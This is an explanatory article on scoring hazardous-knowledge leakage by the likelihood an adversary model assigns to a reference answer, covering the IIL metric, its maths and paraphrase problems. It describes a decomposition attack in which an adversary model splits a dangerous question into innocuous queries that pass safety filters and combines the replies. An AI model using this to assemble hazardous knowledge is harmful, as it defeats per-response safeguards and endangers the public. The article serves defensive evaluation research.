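# Reference-Answer Likelihood as a Measure of Hazardous Knowledge Leakage

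## Scoring what an adversary knows by the probability of a known answer

Reference-answer likelihood measures how much hazardous knowledge someone could gather from a language model's responses. Evaluators choose a question whose answer they judge too dangerous to hand out, and they write down the correct answer (the reference answer) in advance. A second language model stands in for the person who wants to know it. Language models continue text by giving a probability to each possible next piece, so the evaluators can record the probability this second model gives to the reference answer, before and after adding the responses to its prompt. If the responses contained information about the answer, the probability should rise.

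Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, but a person can still ask a number of ordinary questions and combine the ordinary replies. The method addresses this gap. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) call such a person an inferential adversary, in contrast to a security adversary, who tries to force one forbidden output out of the model, as in a jailbreak. The model that answers the questions is the queried model (the "victim" in their paper), and the model that stands in for the person is the adversary model.

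### Why single responses are the wrong unit

Most safety tests grade outputs one at a time. Their usual metric, the attack success rate, is the share of attempts that end in an explicitly forbidden output. An inferential adversary can learn everything they wanted without getting such an output, and the attack is then counted as a failure.

Suppose, for example, the birthplace of the Granny Smith apple were a secret, and the reference answer were "New South Wales". One response mentions that Maria Ann Smith, who gave the apple its name, kept an orchard at Eastwood. A response to a separate question mentions that Eastwood is now a suburb of Sydney. Neither response contains the answer. The first doesn't specify which Eastwood, and England has places of that name too. The second has nothing to do with apples. But anyone who reads both and knows where Sydney is can work out the answer. A reviewer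 who saw the two responses separately would be right to pass both.

Privacy researchers encountered this problem earlier, as Glukhov and colleagues point out. Deleting names from a dataset did not make the people in it anonymous, because outsiders could combine the remaining information. Researchers responded with differential privacy, a mathematical framework that bounds the additional risk to an individual from releasing data. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, deals with combination differently. Its evaluation model splits a response into claims, rates how easily a reader could find each one in public sources, and separately rates how hard the claims are to integrate. A reviewer may call the response high-risk even if every claim in it is public. This catches cases where the queried model combines the information itself, but in the leakage setting the adversary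 combines it after the last response has passed review.

The apple example also depends on knowing where Sydney is, which the responses did not say. Some adversaries would know this, some would not, and some would already know the whole answer. The last group would learn nothing from the responses, so a high probability after reading them is not by itself evidence of leakage. Glukhov and colleagues therefore measure marginal risk, which compares how well the adversary model answers after the exchange with how well it answers without it.

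This subtraction has a longer history in quantitative information flow, the branch of computer security that measures how much a system's visible behavior reveals about a secret. The field often measures the adversary's probability of guessing the secret in a single try. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) identifies a problem with the traditional definition of leakage, which uses the adversary's prior knowledge both to represent what the adversary believes and as the baseline for judging their success. In a particular run, those beliefs can be a misleading baseline. Suppose an adversary model is nearly certain at first that the apple came from New Zealand and gives the right answer a probability of only 0.01. If the responses raise this to 0.18, the increase is eighteenfold, yet a model without that initial belief might have given the right answer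 a probability of 0.18 before reading anything. The subtraction is still necessary, but different adversary models can yield different results from the same responses because they start from different probabilities.

### The likelihood of a fixed text

A language model handles text in tokens, units that are often words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one. Evaluators need the probability of a whole answer, and the chain rule of probability supplies it. For an answer of T tokens:

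P(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × p(token T | prompt, tokens 1 to T−1)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the part of the answer that precedes it. The product is the likelihood of the answer.

Products of this kind shrink quickly. Two hundred tokens at a probability of one half each give a number with sixty zeros after the decimal point. Researchers therefore usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

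log P(answer | prompt) = log p(token 1 | …) + log p(token 2 | …) + … + log p(token T | …)

This sum is the log-likelihood. It is zero for an answer the model gives with certainty and negative for every other answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A gain of one nat multiplies the likelihood by about 2.718, and a gain of about 0.693 nats doubles it. The negative of the log-likelihood is the surprisal, which measures how unexpected a text is in its context.

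*The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2025) ends its full chain-rule product with the probability that the text stops. Without that factor, the score covers every continuation that begins with the answer, so "New South Wales, or possibly Victoria" counts towards "New South Wales". Including the factor limits the score to text that stops after "New South Wales". Either choice is defensible, provided evaluators make the same one both times.

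To obtain the factors, the evaluators append the reference answer to the prompt, run the model on the combined text, and record the probability it assigns to each answer token given the preceding tokens. This is called teacher forcing. At every position, the model receives the correct preceding tokens, even if it would have chosen different ones. For example, the adversary model might favor "Zealand" after "New", but the evaluators still record the probability of "South" and supply "South" as the next token. Because the whole text is known from the start, one pass through the model yields all the factors, and the model doesn't have to generate the answer.

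Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, scores a fixed text in this way under two different contexts. Lorup states explicitly that the comparison shows which context better accounts for the text, but not that the model would produce it when writing freely.

Teacher forcing requires access to token probabilities, which not every model offers. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions in higher mathematics, scored answers by log-likelihood only for models with open weights, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. It used generated text for closed models because their probabilities were not accessible. An interface that lists only the few most likely next tokens would help only partly, since the tokens of an unlikely answer tend to be missing from the list. This is less of a limitation for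 measuring leakage, because only the adversary model has to expose its probabilities. The queried model can be a closed commercial system that shows evaluators only text.

### The procedure, with a worked example

The measurement has four steps.

1. Fix the question, the reference answer and the layout of the prompt before looking at any response.
2. Give the adversary model the question alone and compute the likelihood of the reference answer. This is the before score.
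3. Put the queried model's responses into the prompt and leave everything else as it was.
4. Compute the likelihood of the same reference answer again. This is the after score.

The log ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the after score to the before score. It is positive if the responses raised the probability that the adversary model assigns to the answer, zero if they left it unchanged, and negative if they lowered it.

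In the apple example, suppose "New South Wales" is three tokens, one per word, and the adversary model assigns them the following invented probabilities.

| Token | Before | After | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.588 |
| South | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.693 |
| Wales | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.054 |
| Whole answer | 0.18 | 0.684 | 1.335 |

The before score is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the after score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684, so the answer has become 3.8 times as likely. Its surprisal has fallen from 1.715 nats to 0.380, a drop of 1.335 nats, which is the natural logarithm of 3.8.

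The last column shows that most of the gain comes from "New" and "South", the two points where the answer could have gone elsewhere. "Wales" adds almost nothing because it was already easy to predict after "New South". *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026), a work on fine-tuning, calls this per-token difference the conditional information gain, meaning the reduction in a token's surprisal that the added information brings beyond what the preceding tokens already explain. Summed over the answer, these gains equal the log ratio exactly. The breakdown is a useful check because a gain that comes mostly from punctuation or stock phrases would be poor evidence that anything leaked.

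*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) already provides the full procedure for harmless questions. It defines "contextual log-likelihood gain" as the log-likelihood of the correct answer's tokens with a document in the prompt minus their log-likelihood without it. The study tested six models on 6,557 trivia questions and also had them write answers. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B's written answers rose from 0.708 to 0.888 with the correct document, and fell to 0.358 when the right answer in the document was swapped for a wrong one. So models of this size do take up what the prompt contains, including falsehoods. This task is easier than the one leakage poses, because the correct documents generally state the answer outright and the model doesn't have to infer it from parts.

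An adversary model also does not need to be an expert for its after score to be informative. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text on dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful applications). The models lacked the filtered knowledge but could still use it when it appeared in the prompt. A model can therefore have a low before score and a high after score, which the method needs to detect leakage to a novice.

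Step 3 involves a choice about what goes into the prompt. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), a preprint by Glukhov, Han and colleagues, the adversary model first extracts the part of each response that bears on the question, and the after score depends on the accumulated extracts rather than the raw responses. The preprint includes a proof that processing the responses cannot increase the expected leakage, but the proof concerns idealized probabilities. A real language model may well do better with a tidy extract than with pages of raw text, and it may add some of its own knowledge to the extract. Evaluators who want the score to reflect only the queried model's words should use the raw responses, or report both versions.

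### Option letters and written-out answers

The apple example scored a written-out answer. Much of the literature scores a letter instead, and the two forms measure different things.

In the option-letter form, the prompt contains a multiple-choice question with lettered options, such as New Zealand as A, New South Wales as B, Tasmania as C and Kent as D. If B is the correct answer, the score is the probability that the next token is "B". In the free-text form, the prompt contains no options, and the score is the likelihood of the full reference answer.

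With multiple-choice questions, the prompt already contains the correct answer, and the adversary model only has to select its letter. A model with no relevant knowledge that follows the format will assign each of four letters a probability of about 0.25, so the largest possible log ratio from that starting point is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. A written-out answer has no such floor. Its probability might start at one in a million, and a rise from there to near certainty is a gain of 13.8 nats. The two kinds of score are therefore not directly comparable, since a gain of one nat is most of the available range for letters but a small step for free text. The free-text form is closer to the situation of a real adversary, who rarely has a list of four options that includes the right answer. It also brings difficulties that letters avoid, chiefly that an answer can have many correct wordings.

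*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* used a hybrid method. It computed the log-likelihood of each of three written-out options and took the option with the highest value as the model's choice, so it used the likelihood of whole texts only to rank them.

The main published leakage experiment, by Glukhov and colleagues, uses the option-letter form. Its questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The paper's theory allows a set of answers to count as hazardous, and multiple choice is the special case in which the set has one member.

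No published study appears to have applied the free-text form to hazardous knowledge that leaks through a queried model's responses, but separate studies have used parts of the method. *DETER* (2026), a study of tamper resistance through suppression during pretraining, scored the full text of correct answers on medical and biology benchmarks, with no options or worked examples in the prompt. The largest benchmark, MedQuAD, supplied 16,407 answered medical questions. The prompts included no responses from another model, so the scores measure what a model holds in its own parameters. O'Brien and colleagues also test a model's own knowledge, and they add cloze questions, which show no options, because models can exploit shortcuts in multiple choice. Liu and colleagues make the before-and-after comparison, but on trivia. Nobody seems to have tested whether the free-text score behaves well on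 long technical answers that an adversary must assemble from many responses.

### The case for likelihood over generated answers

An alternative to scoring the probability of a known answer is to have the adversary model write its own answer and then grade it. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) does this for privacy, in a study of research agents whose outgoing queries can reveal confidential information. An adversary model attempts the private questions without seeing the reference answers. A second model judges each answer and labels it as a full match, a partial match, or incorrect or unsupported. The judge is instructed to accept "40 dollars" as a full match for "$40", whereas the likelihood of a single reference answer depends on its exact wording.

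Against that, likelihood is cheap. It needs no judge, and two passes through the adversary model give both scores. With option letters each pass adds a single probability distribution to read. The researchers behind *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) took this shortcut when they checked whether a model's written reasoning gave its answer away. Their classifier had to choose among five letters, and they read the five probabilities in one pass instead of sampling a reply. Sampling also adds noise. If the true probability of an answer is 0.18, a hundred samples estimate it with a standard error of about 0.04. If it is one in a million and the responses raise it a hundredfold, a hundred samples before and a hundred after will almost certainly contain no correct answer at all, while the log ratio registers 4.6 nats. (Whether a rise from one in a million to one in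 ten thousand should worry anyone is a separate matter.)

Likelihood also captures changes in confidence that right-or-wrong marking misses, which is why Glukhov and colleagues reject plain accuracy. Suppose several responses raise the probability of the correct letter from 0.30 to 0.40, while a wrong letter stays ahead at 0.42. Accuracy is zero before and after. If one more response raises the correct letter to 0.43, the answer is marked correct and that response gets all the credit, although it added only 0.03 and the earlier ones added 0.10. This is a serious defect when the danger builds up over a series of small disclosures.

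The best direct evidence on sensitivity comes from outside the study of hazardous knowledge. Lorup tested a 7-billion-parameter model in which two roles reason privately and exchange public messages. In one version, the second role could read the first role's private reasoning. In the other, a mask blocked direct access, so a good measure should give different results for the two versions. Counting shared four-token sequences gave 84% leakage in the masked version, because both roles had independently derived the same equations. After Lorup removed sequences already present in the prompt and the public messages, the figures were 64% without the mask and 54% with it. Planted nonsense strings never appeared in the second role's text, because the model ignored them even when they were visible. The likelihood test replaced the private reasoning with a block from another sample and rescored the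 same later text. The original block made that text more likely than the replacement did in 54.4% of cases without the mask and 13.6% with it.

The planted-string test is the most relevant evidence for choosing between the two methods. It relied on generation and detected nothing, even though the information was in plain view, so a model's failure to write something is weak evidence that it has not read it. An adversary model with safety training might likewise refuse to write out a hazardous answer it had fully worked out, and a judge would record no leakage. The likelihood score depends less directly on willingness to answer, although a strong tendency to refuse will also lower the probability of the reference answer, both before and after. Lorup's result rests on one small model, and the average shifts were slight, at 0.068 nats per token without the mask and 0.022 with it.

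The last reason to use likelihood is that computing it produces only numbers, with no new hazardous text to contain. Grading generated answers on a hazardous subject means producing such text, possibly thousands of variants, some of them more useful than the reference answer. Somebody qualified still has to write and guard the reference answers, but those are in one known file that evaluators can keep under restricted access.

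## Turning two probabilities into a measure of leakage

The procedure gives evaluators a before and an after score for each question. To compare questions, queried models or defenses, they have to reduce each pair to one number, and their choice of formula affects which leaks look serious. A rise from 0.01 to 0.30 is more serious than a rise from 0.50 to 1.00 under some formulas and less serious under others.

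### Five summaries of the same pair

Writing p_before and p_after for the two scores, the main candidates are:

1. Difference in probability: p_after − p_before
2. Log ratio: ln(p_after / p_before)
3. Change in log-odds: ln(p_after / (1 − p_after)) − ln(p_before / (1 − p_before))
4. Wrong to right: whether the adversary model's most probable answer was wrong before the responses and right after them
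5. Impermissible information leakage (IIL): p_after × ln(p_after / p_before)

The difference between the two probabilities is the easiest measure to interpret. If the adversary model samples an answer from its own probabilities, the difference is the increase in its chance of being right. In the apple example, the probability rose from 0.18 to 0.684, so the difference is 0.504. But when both probabilities are small, the difference is small even if the relative change is large. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand gives a difference of only about 0.001.

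The log ratio depends only on the factor by which the probability grew, so for that same rise it is 6.9 nats. Information theorists call this log ratio pointwise mutual information.

The odds of an answer are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is not. By Bayes' rule, the change in log-odds is the logarithm of how much more probable the responses would be if the answer were right than if it were wrong. In a choice between two answers, this change therefore measures the strength of the evidence regardless of the adversary's starting probability. For very small probabilities, it nearly equals the log ratio, but near certainty the two can differ greatly. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 has a log ratio of only 0.095, but the log-odds increase by 2.398 because the odds have gone from 9 to 99. The change in log-odds becomes infinite if the after score reaches 1.

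The wrong-to-right rate, which Glukhov and colleagues report alongside IIL, is the easiest summary to explain to an outsider. It is the share of the adversary model's initially wrong answers that become right. It ignores answers that go from right to wrong, and it is above zero even when the responses are worthless. An adversary model that read irrelevant text and guessed at random among four options both times would turn a quarter of its wrong answers into right ones. Subtracting the answers that went from right to wrong would cancel these chance gains.

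The table applies all five to some simple cases with four-option questions. Log ratios, log-odds and IIL are in nats.

| Before → after | Difference | Log ratio | Change in log-odds | Wrong to right | IIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 → 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.197 | 4.394 | Yes | 1.978 |
| 0.001 → 0.009 | 0.008 | 2.197 | 2.205 | No | 0.020 |
| 0.01 → 0.30 | 0.29 | 3.401 | 3.748 | Possibly | 1.020 |
| 0.50 → 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.693 | Infinite | No | 0.693 |

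The third row is marked "possibly" because one of the other three options could have a probability above 0.30. In the fourth row, the right answer already had the highest probability or was tied for the highest.

### Why IIL includes the after score twice

The first two rows illustrate the reason Glukhov and colleagues give for using IIL. In both, the right answer becomes nine times as likely, so the log ratio is the same. But one adversary ends up assigning the right answer a probability of 90%, while the other assigns it less than 1%. Multiplying the log ratio by the after score gives a value 100 times as large for the adversary at 90%.

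Multiplying by the after score makes IIL depend on that score's absolute size. This is a strength if the score represents what an adversary believes. But a poorly calibrated model will distort the weight as well as the ratio, and for a long written-out answer the after score can be so small that IIL is close to zero whatever the responses revealed.

Elementary calculus gives the range. For a fixed before score, the derivative of IIL with respect to the after score is

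ln(p_after / p_before) + 1

IIL reaches its minimum of −p_before / e when p_after = p_before / e, or about 37% of the before score. It then rises with the after score, passing through zero where the two scores are equal and reaching its maximum of −ln(p_before) when the after score is 1. This maximum is the answer's initial surprisal, so an adversary model cannot gain more information than it initially lacked. With a before score of 0.25, IIL can range from −0.092 to 1.386.

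The range is lopsided, and IIL rises back towards zero once the after score falls below the point where IIL is lowest. Responses that lower the right answer's score from 0.50 to 0.18 give an IIL of about −0.18, but responses that lower it to zero give an IIL of zero, the same as responses that don't change it. An IIL near zero is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluators also report the two scores.

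Averages are affected more seriously. Suppose the responses move one question from 0.10 to 0.90 and another from 0.90 to 0.10. The average probability of a right answer stays at 0.50, but the two IIL values are 1.978 and −0.220, with a mean of 0.879. Random disturbance has the same effect on a smaller scale. If the before score is always 0.25 and irrelevant text moves it to 0.45 half the time and 0.05 the other half, mean IIL is 0.092, while the mean difference is zero and the mean log ratio is −0.511. So a positive mean IIL does not by itself show that the responses contained anything useful, which is one reason to measure it against a control context as well as against the question alone.

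### A partial answer against a certain one

The rise from 0.01 to 0.30 is a larger leak than the rise from 0.50 to 1.00 when measured by IIL or the log ratio, but a smaller one when measured by the difference in probability or the change in log-odds.

IIL's order is defensible if the aim is to measure what the queried model contributed. The adversary who started at 0.50 already had an even chance, and the responses could at most double it. The other adversary started at 0.01, so nearly all of its 0.30 chance came from the responses. A 30% chance may also be enough for someone who can check candidate answers. Three independent guesses at 0.30 include the right answer 66% of the time, compared with 3% at 0.01.

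The case against it rests on what each adversary can do afterwards. One has the answer, while the other will be wrong seven times in ten and, if it cannot test its guesses, cannot tell which are wrong. When a mistake would be expensive or dangerous for an adversary, going from an even chance to certainty could be what leads them to act.

A small adjustment would also not reverse the order. Starting from 0.01, an after score of about 0.22 gives the same IIL as the move from 0.50 to certainty. Starting from one in a million, which is plausible for a written-out answer, about 0.06 is enough, although that adversary would still be wrong 94% of the time. I think IIL too readily treats such cases as equally dangerous, although it is sensible to treat the queried model's contributions as comparable.

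IIL is therefore weak here as a ranking of danger, but better as a ranking of how much the queried model added.

One rule from computer security uses only the after score. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* proposes that a system answering queries about secret data reject a query if the attacker would then assign a probability above 0.15 to the actual secret. The system has to check this for every possible secret, because a rejection that occurred only for the real one would reveal it. Under this limit, the rise to 0.009 is acceptable and the rises to 0.30 and 1.00 are not. But an adversary who started at 0.50 was over the limit before asking anything, so the rule does not measure what the responses added. If evaluators publish both scores for each question, readers can apply either standard.

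### Adding up a series of responses

Since the danger lies in combining responses, evaluators may want to follow the score from one response to the next. Log ratios make this easy. If the probability goes from p0 to p1 and then to p2,

ln(p1 / p0) + ln(p2 / p1) = ln(p2 / p0)

If a probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and then to 0.9, its logarithm increases by 1.099 nats each time, and the total of 2.197 nats is the same as for a single rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Differences in probability and changes in log-odds also add up exactly.

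IIL values do not add up across steps. The step from 0.1 to 0.3 gives 0.3 × 1.099 = 0.33 and the step from 0.3 to 0.9 gives 0.9 × 1.099 = 0.99, for a total of 1.32. Calculating the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 in one step gives 1.98. The stepwise total is lower by (p2 − p1) × ln(p1 / p0) because it weights the first gain by 0.3, while the single-step calculation weights it by 0.9.

Finer steps make the shortfall larger. Eight equal steps of 0.1 sum to 0.92, and as the steps become very small the sum approaches 0.8, the total change in probability. A monitoring system that added up IIL response by response would therefore report less than half the overall figure for an adversary who learned the answer very gradually. Adding up steps can also overstate leakage. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and falls back to 0.1, the steps sum to 0.22 although the adversary model ends where it began. Evaluators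 should therefore compute IIL once, from the first and last scores.

Even with log ratios, the total gain should be attributed to the responses in combination, because each response's share depends on the order in which they are read. Suppose the response about the orchard at Eastwood raises the probability of "New South Wales" from 0.18 to 0.20, and the response about the suburb of Sydney then raises it to 0.684. The first response adds 0.105 nats and the second adds 1.230. In the opposite order, the response about the orchard might well have accounted for most of the gain.

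Glukhov and colleagues also prove a bound on how expected IIL accumulates, where expected IIL is the average over the replies that the queried model might give. If a defense limits expected IIL to ε for any one interaction, the total over k separate interactions is at most kε plus terms for the dependence between interactions. This bound is compatible with the failure of leakage to add up in a single run. An ideal Bayesian reader's expected next probability equals its present one, so the shortfall averages to zero over all the replies that reader expects, but a language model need not behave this way.

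Enforcing the bound makes the system less useful to ordinary users. The preprint by Glukhov and colleagues describes a defense that returns the real reply with a fixed probability and otherwise returns something harmless, such as an empty string. That probability is ε divided by the worst-case expected leakage of one reply. If the worst case were 1 nat and ε were 0.1, users would get a real reply one time in ten, and harmless users would lose nine tenths of the benefit. Spreading a fixed total over more interactions makes ε smaller for each one, so real replies become even rarer.

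### Hazardous answers, all answers and single runs

Expected IIL resembles mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Both calculate p_after × ln(p_after / p_before) for each answer and average over possible replies. Expected IIL sums this only over the hazardous answers, while mutual information includes every answer the adversary might believe.

The distinction matters when responses mislead the adversary. Suppose an adversary model gives each of four possible origins for an apple a probability of 0.25, and the responses convince it that the apple came from Tasmania. The sum over all four answers is 1.386 nats, as large as if it had learned the truth, but the IIL for New South Wales, the correct answer, is zero. Glukhov and colleagues argue that a provider has no reason to prevent this outcome, because the adversary has become confident in something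 harmless. The IIL is still positive if the responses only rule out two wrong answers. With the remaining two at 0.50 each, it is 0.347 nats. Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use mutual information itself to study attacks on language models and express leakage in bits per query.

If several answers count as hazardous, the theory adds up their IIL terms. This can create apparent leakage when the answers are different wordings of the same fact. Suppose two correct wordings each start at a probability of 0.20, and the responses move them to 0.35 and 0.05. The fact's total probability under the adversary model is still 0.40, but the IIL terms sum to 0.127. Adding the probabilities before applying the formula gives the correct value of zero.

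Mutual information is also an average. A program may have a small average leakage and still reveal the entire secret in some runs, as Chu, Hashimoto and Seki (2019) point out in *Quantifying Dynamic Leakage*. Bielova, in *Dynamic Leakage*, similarly objects that average measures do not specify what an attacker learns from one concrete output. Researchers in quantitative information flow call measures that specify this "dynamic" or "pointwise", and the IIL of one recorded exchange is such a measure.

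A measure of leakage from a single run has to separate accuracy from certainty. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider's *Belief in Information Flow* gives the example of an attacker who believes that a password is A with probability 0.98, and B or C with probability 0.01 each. The password is C. The attacker tries A, fails, and now gives B and C a probability of 0.50 each. The attacker's uncertainty has increased, so a measure based on reduced uncertainty shows no leakage, even though the attacker's belief is now much more accurate.

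Clarkson and colleagues therefore measure accuracy, using relative entropy (also called Kullback–Leibler divergence) as the distance between beliefs. The distance from a belief to the truth is the surprisal of the true password, which here falls by log2(0.50 / 0.01), or 5.64 bits. This is the log ratio in bits instead of nats (one bit is 0.693 nats).

*A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* defines a slightly different quantity. For an adversary trying to estimate the whole distribution of secrets, it equals the relative entropy between the belief after the run and the belief before it. In an example from Bielova, the adversary learns half of a two-bit secret, yet the traditional calculation gives −0.33 bits. The new measure gives 3 bits. For the password, it gives 5.64 bits, with B and C contributing 2.82 each. The term for C is the IIL of the true password.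 IIL is therefore the hazardous answer's term in the relative entropy, which is why it ignores shifts in probability among wrong answers and can be negative even though the full sum cannot.

*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) defines a more cautious measure for cases where nobody has specified which secret matters. It compares an adversary's chance of correctly guessing some attribute of the secret data after seeing one output with the chance before, and uses the attribute for which the ratio is greatest. For a finite set of secrets, the result is the largest log ratio of any secret (*Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, 2023), which would be 1.386 nats in the Tasmania example. Evaluators who have a reference answer do not need this measure, and using it would lead them to count false leads as leaks.

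### The measurement on WMDP

The main use of IIL so far is an experiment that Glukhov and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The WMDP questions are only stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the researchers kept just those that at least one of two safety classifiers flagged as unsafe. This left 126 questions in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity.

The three adversary models were small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct. Each could interact with a larger queried model up to six times per question. The adversary model divided the question into simpler ones and collected the relevant parts of the replies. Filters screened the exchanges, and a blocked query returned nothing.

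Before starting, the researchers excluded questions on which the adversary model's initial answer entropy was under 0.25. Entropy is the average surprisal of the model's own answer, so a low value means that the model strongly favored one letter, with a probability of about 0.97 at the cutoff. Most of these favored answers were correct, and those questions could add almost nothing to IIL, so excluding them probably raised the averages. The cutoff also removed questions on which the model was confidently wrong, where the possible gain is largest. Because entropies differ between adversary models, the three may not have been tested on the same questions.

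Average IIL was higher with this method than with an adapted jailbreak used for comparison. The wrong-to-right rate showed that adversary models changed their answers as well as their confidence. The advantage persisted when the queried model had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. That model's own accuracy on WMDP had fallen from 0.660 to 0.375, but its responses still helped another model answer the questions.

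On one biology question, for example, the adversary model initially assigned a probability of 10% to the correct letter and 84% to a wrong one. Afterwards it assigned 98.5% to the correct letter. The log ratio is 2.29 nats and the IIL is 2.25, close to the maximum of 2.30 for that starting probability. The researchers chose this question as a successful case, so it doesn't show what a typical result looks like.

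The October 2024 preprint by Glukhov and colleagues is more useful for numerical averages, but it reports a different experiment from the ICLR version, so its figures should not stand in for that version's averages. The preprint used two adversary models, covered only biology and chemistry, and selected questions with one safety classifier. Under the same querying method, mean IIL in biology was 0.95 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.59 for Llama-8B-Instruct, with standard errors of 0.22 and 0.09. In chemistry, the means were 0.48 and 0.38.

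The biology means differ by 0.36, which is about 1.5 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, so the gap could be partly due to chance. The ICLR version also reports large differences between adversary models, but cautions that these are hard to interpret because the models differ in ability and initial probabilities.

It is also unclear whether IIL is measured in bits or nats. Its definition uses "log" without a base, and the entropy cutoff matches the stated 0.97 only if the researchers calculated entropy in bits. An IIL of 0.95 is equivalent to a rise in probability from 0.25 to about 0.81 if the unit is nats, but only to about 0.67 if it is bits. A typical question may not show either rise, since a mean of 0.95 could also come from 42% of questions scoring 2.25 and the rest scoring zero.

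## Paraphrase: one answer, many wordings

The likelihood of a reference answer is the probability that the adversary model assigns to one particular string. Evaluators want the probability it assigns to the underlying fact in any wording, which can be much higher. For example, "New South Wales" and "NSW" name the same place, but a language model divides its probability between them, so a score based only on "New South Wales" leaves out the probability assigned to "NSW".

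The two probabilities are related by

P(wording) = P(fact) × P(wording | fact)

where the last factor is the wording's share of the fact's total probability. In logarithms, the log ratio of the reference wording is the log ratio of the fact plus the log ratio of the share. If the share stays constant, it cancels. A rare wording then has a low score both before and after, but its log ratio is still correct. IIL has no such protection, because it multiplies by the after score. If the wording always has a tenth of the fact's probability, its IIL is a tenth of the fact's IIL.

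However, the share will often change, because a model that has just read "NSW" several times is more likely to write "NSW" itself. This can make the log ratio too high or too low. For example, if the probability of the fact stays at 0.50 while the reference wording's share rises from 0.40 to 0.90, the log ratio is 0.811 nats, even though the adversary model has only picked up a wording.

### Surface form competition

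*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this division of probability its name. One of its examples is a multiple-choice question about what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a language model also gives probability to "bathtub", which is not listed. "Whirlpool bath" can then receive less probability than "puddle", another option, even if the model strongly favors baths.

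Their correction divides an option's probability after the full question by its probability after a short generic lead-in, such as the word "because", so options that are improbable in any context are no longer penalized for it. On 16 sets of multiple-choice questions, the corrected score was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on which GPT-2 or GPT-3 model did the scoring. It lowered accuracy on some sets, including one of easy science questions where the largest GPT-3 model fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. The leakage log ratio has the same form as this correction, with the question alone in place of the generic lead-in, which is why a constant share cancels.

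Holtzman and colleagues also tested whether competition caused the low scores. In one question from COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, a model must complete "The bar closed because" with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 chose the first, although bars usually close at a fixed hour. The researchers then reversed the sentences and had the model score one fixed ending, "the bar closed", after each cause. The options could not compete because there was only one string to score, and GPT-3 chose correctly. In the original order, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20, a factor of about 55 if the logarithms are natural. In the reversed order, the same change left the log-probability of the ending at about −12.

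The evidence is less clear across the whole of COPA. Plain likelihood was more accurate on the reversed questions for four of the eight models, equally accurate for one, and less accurate for three, including the largest. Awkward phrasing in the reversed sentences may partly explain this. A leakage measurement resembles the reversed test, since it scores one fixed string after two different contexts. Competition between wordings can still affect it, because the contexts contain responses with their own vocabulary, which can change how the model divides its probability between wordings.

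Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to calculate an upper limit on the effect of competition between synonyms. They added up the probabilities of all the listed options. Unlisted synonyms can hold at most the remaining probability. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, "puddle" would still be behind even if its synonyms held all of the remaining 0.10.

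Showing lettered options in the prompt raised the total probability of the listed options to nearly 100% for all six models tested, but accuracy did not always rise with it. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, total probability and accuracy were strongly negatively correlated for two models (−0.84) and almost perfectly positively correlated for two others. The correction by Holtzman and colleagues generally made the strongest models less accurate. In another MMLU comparison, showing the options without the question raised the total probability from 0 to 67% on average, while accuracy changed by only about six points. Adding the question raised the total by another three points and accuracy by twelve. Text in a prompt can therefore make certain strings much more probable without helping the model pick the correct one.

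These models are several years old, but the distinction still matters when evaluators score strings. More recent work mostly combines several wordings or grades meaning instead.

### Combining the wordings

Suppose the reference answer is "New South Wales" and the adversary model initially gives it a probability of 0.20, with 0.30 for "NSW". The responses use only the abbreviation, and the probabilities become 0.05 and 0.90. The adversary model is now almost certain of the right place. Four ways of scoring the change give these results:

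| Score | Before | After | Change in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference wording alone | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.39 |
| Average of the two log-probabilities | −1.41 | −1.55 | −0.14 |
| Best wording each time | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.10 |
| Total of both wordings | 0.50 | 0.95 | +0.64 |

If we look only at the probability of the reference wording, the responses seem to have misled the adversary model. That probability fell because the reference wording's share of the fact's total probability across all wordings dropped from 0.40 to about 0.05, which outweighed the rise in the total.

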